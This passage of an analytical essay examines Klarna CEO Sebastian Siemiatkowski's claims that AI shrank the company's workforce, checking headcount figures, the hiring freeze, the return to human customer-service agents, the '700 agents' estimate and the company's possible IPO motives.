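Whether Huang is right about an occupation depends on how much more of its work people want once it becomes cheaper. If AI cuts the labour in each translated page by 60%, translators keep the same number of jobs only if customers order two and a half times as many pages. That could happen in software, where most companies have a long list of programs they want but can't afford. It is unlikely in customer service, because shoppers don't have more problems with their parcels when Klarna answers faster. Siemiatkowski's best evidence comes from customer service, where Huang's argument is weakest, so it may be a poor guide to other office jobs.

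## How the warnings fit Klarna's staff cuts and publicity

Apart from the AI assistant, Siemiatkowski's main evidence for his warnings is that Klarna's workforce has more than halved since 2022. AI's share of that decline is hard to determine, partly because he has measured the decline from several different starting points.

### Where the count starts

In June 2025 Siemiatkowski told *The Times Tech Podcast* that Klarna had gone from 5,500 people to 3,000, Hogg reported. Four months later he told Bloomberg that it had gone from 7,400 to 3,000, according to Fore. He gave the starting figure as 7,000 in February 2026 and as "about 6,000" that June. The final figure barely changes, but the fall is 45% from the lowest starting figure and 59% from the highest.

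The most reliable numbers are the year-end counts of full-time employees in Klarna's pre-IPO filing, which Banking Dive summarised. For the end of 2025, Klarna reported a 49% fall since the last quarter of 2022, which implies that about 2,800 employees remained. Siemiatkowski gave the latest figure in an interview with Semafor, *Klarna on the fight for ‘top of wallet’* (2026).

| Date | Employees | Basis |
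|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | about 7,000 | press reports of that month's layoffs |
| End of 2022 | 5,527 | IPO filing |
| End of 2023 | 4,352 | IPO filing |
| End of 2024 | 3,422 | IPO filing |
| End of 2025 | about 2,800 | calculated from Klarna's 49% |
| June 2026 | about 2,700 | Siemiatkowski |

The 5,500 figure is therefore the workforce at the end of 2022, and the 7,400 figure is probably the peak earlier that year. If so, about 1,870 of the 4,400 departures, or 43%, came before 2023. ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022, too late to explain these departures. The layoffs Klarna announced in May 2022 account for about 700 of them.

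AI's part in the next 1,175 departures is also doubtful. Early in 2024 a Klarna spokesperson said that AI did not directly explain the fall in headcount during 2023. With that year included, about 3,050 of the 4,400 departures, or 69%, were not directly caused by AI. The filing counts from the end of 2022 instead. On that basis headcount fell 38% over two years, and 56% of that fall came in 2023.

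In the filing, Klarna attributed the whole two-year fall in staff to a "strategic decision to reduce our overall headcount" and become more efficient by using AI and concentrating on what mattered. It did not separate these causes. Klarna also sold its checkout business in October 2024, and any employees who went with it would have reduced the headcount without AI doing their work.

Siemiatkowski has been franker in some interviews than in others. In June 2025 he partly blamed his own overhiring for the losses that led to the cuts, Edgecliffe-Johnson reported. A year later he told Semafor that Klarna had shrunk "partially through efficiency and partially through the application of AI". That account fits the dates better than the one in which AI halved the company.

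A better argument for AI's importance is that Klarna kept growing with fewer people. From the last quarter of 2022 to the last quarter of 2025, its revenue rose 104% while operating expenses fell 8%. Revenue per employee had reached $1.4 million by spring 2026, around four times the 2022 level, according to City AM's *Klarna swings back to profit after delivering second $1bn quarter*.

That ratio rises for other reasons too. Hogg (2024) suggested in *Klarna has 1,800 employees it hopes AI will render obsolete* that Klarna might be overstating AI's contribution. Interest rates were falling, and many technology companies were earning more per employee because they had cut staff after overhiring in the pandemic. Klarna has since earned more interest from larger, longer loans, and its outsourced agents do not count as employees in the ratio.

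### A hiring freeze with exceptions

Siemiatkowski announced the hiring freeze in an interview with *The Telegraph*. Outsource Accelerator's *Klarna embraces AI, freezes hiring* quotes his reasoning: "Let's not recruit now, let's see how this plays out". He exempted engineers from the freeze and planned no layoffs.

A year later he described the policy in more absolute terms. Fortune's *Klarna stopped all hiring a year ago to replace workers with AI* (2024) reports his claim on Bloomberg Television that Klarna had been able to stop hiring because AI was doing the work of hundreds of staff. Two days after the interview, TechCrunch reported that Klarna was advertising more than 50 jobs. Klarna had also filled positions in policy, software engineering and partnerships, according to the summary in Best of AI's *Klarna's CEO says it stopped hiring thanks to AI* (2024).

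So Klarna was still hiring, but very little. The workforce fell by 21% in 2023 and again in 2024, about what would happen if a fifth of the staff left each year and nobody replaced them. Since Klarna did recruit some people, slightly more than a fifth must have left.

A company without any AI would shrink just as fast if it stopped recruiting. The headcount therefore shows that Klarna kept to its policy of not recruiting, and only its ability to keep running with so few people is evidence about AI. In the same Bloomberg interview, Siemiatkowski said that about 200 people, roughly 6% of the staff, were using AI for their core work. Klarna's filing reported that 96% of employees were using generative AI in some way by August 2024. The gap suggests that many employees used AI but few jobs depended on it.

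Klarna told Hogg that it had not held back promotions, stopped pay rises or put more staff on performance plans to encourage departures. But Siemiatkowski told Edgecliffe-Johnson that reviews of how Klarna works can leave dozens of employees without a role at once. Klarna puts them "on the bench" until a colleague resigns and a position opens. He said 80% find one within days, and the others have to wait longer or leave.

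Siemiatkowski promised the people who stayed a share of the savings. He said in December 2024 that pay would rise faster as AI made the company more efficient, and that employees were "rallying" to use it. By February 2026 compensation had risen by nearly 50%, Munis reported. If that is the average rise per employee, a workforce half the size would cost about three quarters as much as before. Some of the rise may come from lower-paid people leaving, which increases average pay even if nobody gets a raise.

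The arrangement gives employees a reason to help automate their colleagues' work, and eventually their own. It is also the closest Siemiatkowski has come to making an employer share the gains from AI, although the money goes to employees who keep their jobs.

### Fewer than 2,000 by 2030

In August 2024, when Klarna had about 3,800 employees, Siemiatkowski gave a goal of about 2,000 but no deadline. In February 2026, he forecast that the workforce would fall from 3,000 to fewer than 2,000 by 2030, without layoffs.

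This target is easy to meet. With 20% attrition and no replacements, 3,000 employees become 1,920 after two years and about 1,230 after four. To reach 2,000 in four years, Klarna would need to shrink by only about 10% a year, so it could replace about half of those who leave. Starting from the 2,700 employees it had in June 2026, it could replace nearly two thirds. Klarna can therefore hire more freely than it did in 2023 and 2024, and his prediction would still come true.

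Klarna's workforce may already be shrinking more slowly. It fell from about 2,800 to 2,700 in the first half of 2026, roughly a third of the earlier pace, though both figures are rounded. More people could also stay because of higher pay and a weak job market. If Klarna replaced nobody, even a lower attrition rate of 10% a year would leave it with about 1,970 employees after four years.

Meeting the target would therefore prove little about AI. Klarna could also reach it by moving work to contractors, who are not in the headcount. A better test would compare the total hours people work for Klarna, whoever employs them, with the number of customers it serves.

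### The change of May 2025

In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in how Klarna organised customer service, and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna began recruiting human agents again. It wanted to offer flexible, remote work to people such as students and residents of remote areas, according to Mind the Product's *Klarna goes on recruitment drive after ditching AI-first policy* (2025).

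Many headlines treated this as an admission that the AI assistant had failed. Klarna's press office later told the publisher of Futurism's *Boost or Bust* that "lower quality" was a misquote, but the full Bloomberg sentence, which Fore quotes, contains those words. It attributes the lower quality to the emphasis on cost and does not mention AI, so it could also apply to cheap outsourced agents. Still, Klarna had advertised the assistant in 2024 as cheaper than human agents and equal to them in customer satisfaction, so readers had good reason to connect the remark to the assistant.

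Siemiatkowski replied within days. In Kantrowitz (2025), *Klarna CEO: We’re Giving AI More Customer Service Work, Not Less*, he said the assistant was doing work that had taken about 800 people, up from 700, and that the number would keep rising. It still handled two thirds of the chats, so the growth came from harder cases. For example, it could now tell customers why Klarna had refused them a service, which it could not do at launch. He also conceded that he tended to say everything would happen "in three months, when it probably will take three years".

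That admission matters beyond customer service, because both his recession forecast and his complaint about slow politicians depend on how fast change happens. He was joking about his own habits, so twelve is not a literal multiplier for his timelines, but he does tend to predict change too soon.

In June 2026 Semafor's Liz Hoffman put it to Siemiatkowski that Klarna had replaced people with AI, that it had gone badly and that he had backtracked. He called this "actually incorrect". He said the assistant took over the simplest requests and kept its share, while Klarna decided to offer better human service alongside it. Klarna had long treated customer service mainly as a cost, he said, so it had to recruit a different kind of agent and pay more. He said the assistant usually failed because Klarna's systems had not given it the right information, and that some customers who think a decision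 is unfair will not accept a refusal from a machine.

This account fits Klarna's actions better than the claim that it retreated from AI, because the company added people without withdrawing the assistant. But it leaves out his own statement that quality had suffered. He also said that none of the outsourced agents had lost a job, dropping the "as far as I know" he had added in 2024.

The new human jobs also differ from the old ones. On the *20VC* podcast, he compared them to driving for Uber, CX Dive reported. Klarna recruits some of its keenest customers, who log on to earn extra money, and he says satisfaction with them is "through the roof". He expects people to value human service more, as they did handmade furniture once factories made cheap furniture. This supports his view that some work will survive because customers want a person. But occasional shifts are a poor substitute for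 a full-time job, so the example does little to address his own worry about people who lose their income.

Klarna's costs show no sign of a collapse in its need for people. Klarna's *Second Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) reports $57 million in spending on customer service and operations, 18% more than a year earlier. The value of purchases made through Klarna also grew by 18%, so this spending was no longer falling relative to purchases. However, the category covers more than customer service, and paying agents more would also raise it.

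### Doubts about the 700

Gergely Orosz, who tested the assistant for The Pragmatic Engineer in February 2024, was harsher on X than in his newsletter. IBTimes UK's *This £5.5B Start-Up Laid Off 700 Employees 2 Years Ago* quotes his first impressions, in which he called the assistant "underwhelming", said it recited Klarna's help pages and quickly passed him to a person, and doubted that it had replaced 700 agents overnight. He thought it was mostly a filter in front of customer support.

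A filter can still save a lot of work, and Klarna's numbers allow a rough check of how much. If a full-time agent works 160 hours a month, 700 agents work 112,000 hours, or just under three minutes for each of the first month's 2.3 million conversations. That is a believable saving for routine questions, with agents handling several chats at once. It is too high if many of the conversations ended as Orosz's did, because a person then had to do the work anyway.

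Klarna's later figures don't quite match its earlier ones. In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Kantrowitz that the assistant handled 1.3 million "errands" a month, equal to the work of 800 people. By the same calculation, that is about six minutes each, twice as long as in 2024. Harder cases could explain part of the difference, but an errand may be a different unit from a conversation. Without knowing Klarna's method, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the rise from 700 to 800 workers came from extra work.

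Growth then slowed. Klarna put the figure at 853 in November 2025, and Siemiatkowski put it at about 850 in June 2026. AI models improved greatly over those months, and Klarna's active customers rose from 111 million to 120 million in the year to June. If the figures are comparable, the assistant quickly took over the simple requests and has made slow progress with the rest.

Others have presented the estimate of full-time equivalents as a count of people. Sequoia Capital, an investor in Klarna, wrote in its summary of the podcast interview that Klarna saved about $40 million a year by "replacing 700 full-time contractors". Saying that Klarna replaced people makes a stronger pitch for an investor than citing a full-time equivalent.

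### The IPO and the question of motive

In February 2025 Noam Scheiber of *The New York Times* published the most serious challenge to Siemiatkowski's account. Drawing on former employees and recordings of company meetings, he reported that AI gave a shrinking company a story to tell investors before its IPO. He also found that other companies had long since automated some of the tasks Klarna said AI had taken over. The recordings are harder to dismiss than the accounts of former employees, who may hold grudges. Headcount figures also support Scheiber on one important point, that Klarna was already shrinking before it could offer AI as the explanation.

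The timing of Siemiatkowski's warnings also fits Klarna's preparations to go public. Klarna submitted a confidential draft of its IPO filing in November 2024, and a month later he said on television that the company had stopped hiring and that AI could do every job. Investors may think a company that loses a fifth of its staff each year is in trouble, but the same decline looks like progress if AI is behind it. Hoffman noted on Semafor's programme that technology shares trade much higher than bank shares, which gives a regulated bank a reason to look like a technology company.

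The story was probably worth more to Klarna than the savings. As a lender, Klarna depends far more on judging borrowers well than on cutting the cost of answering their questions. By November 2025 the company put the assistant's saving at $60 million. Klarna's *Annual Report 2025* shows credit losses rising from 5.4 billion to 7.9 billion kronor that year, an increase of about $250 million, or four times the saving.

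Existing shareholders had the most to gain from a high price. In the IPO, they sold about 29 million shares at $40 each, while Klarna sold 5 million new ones, so roughly 85% of the money from the main sale went to existing shareholders. Klarna raised $169 million after costs. By 16 November 2026 the shares had fallen to $13.63, about a third of the IPO price, according to Dagens PS's *Klarna-chefen oroas inte av honungsfällorna* (2026).

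Siemiatkowski has said he felt a "moral responsibility" to tell politicians what AI could do. He has also admitted to "self-promotion, for sure". Some of his statements were inconvenient for Klarna. He predicted a recession three months before its IPO, although Klarna is a lender whose customers repay less reliably when they lose their jobs. He recalled on *20VC* that the 2024 announcement also made people angry because they thought Klarna was laying off staff.

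Siemiatkowski continued his warnings after the IPO, and five months later he sided with Amodei on white-collar jobs. This is some evidence that he didn't make them only to sell the shares, though Klarna still had a share price to support once it was listed. In November 2026, after a turbulent autumn for technology companies exposed to AI, he told the news agency TT that the turbulence had no direct effect on financial technology shares such as Klarna's. Before the IPO he had tied Klarna's future closely to AI. The two statements can both be true, and each was useful to Klarna when he made it.

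Siemiatkowski's warning that white-collar jobs will disappear can be true even if it serves his interests. His motives matter most for claims that only Klarna can check, such as the 700 figure or the share of departures due to AI. If Klarna exaggerates what AI can do in order to impress investors, it exaggerates the threat to jobs by the same amount, because Siemiatkowski uses the same figures for both. Data from outside the company, such as call-centre employment, do not have this problem.
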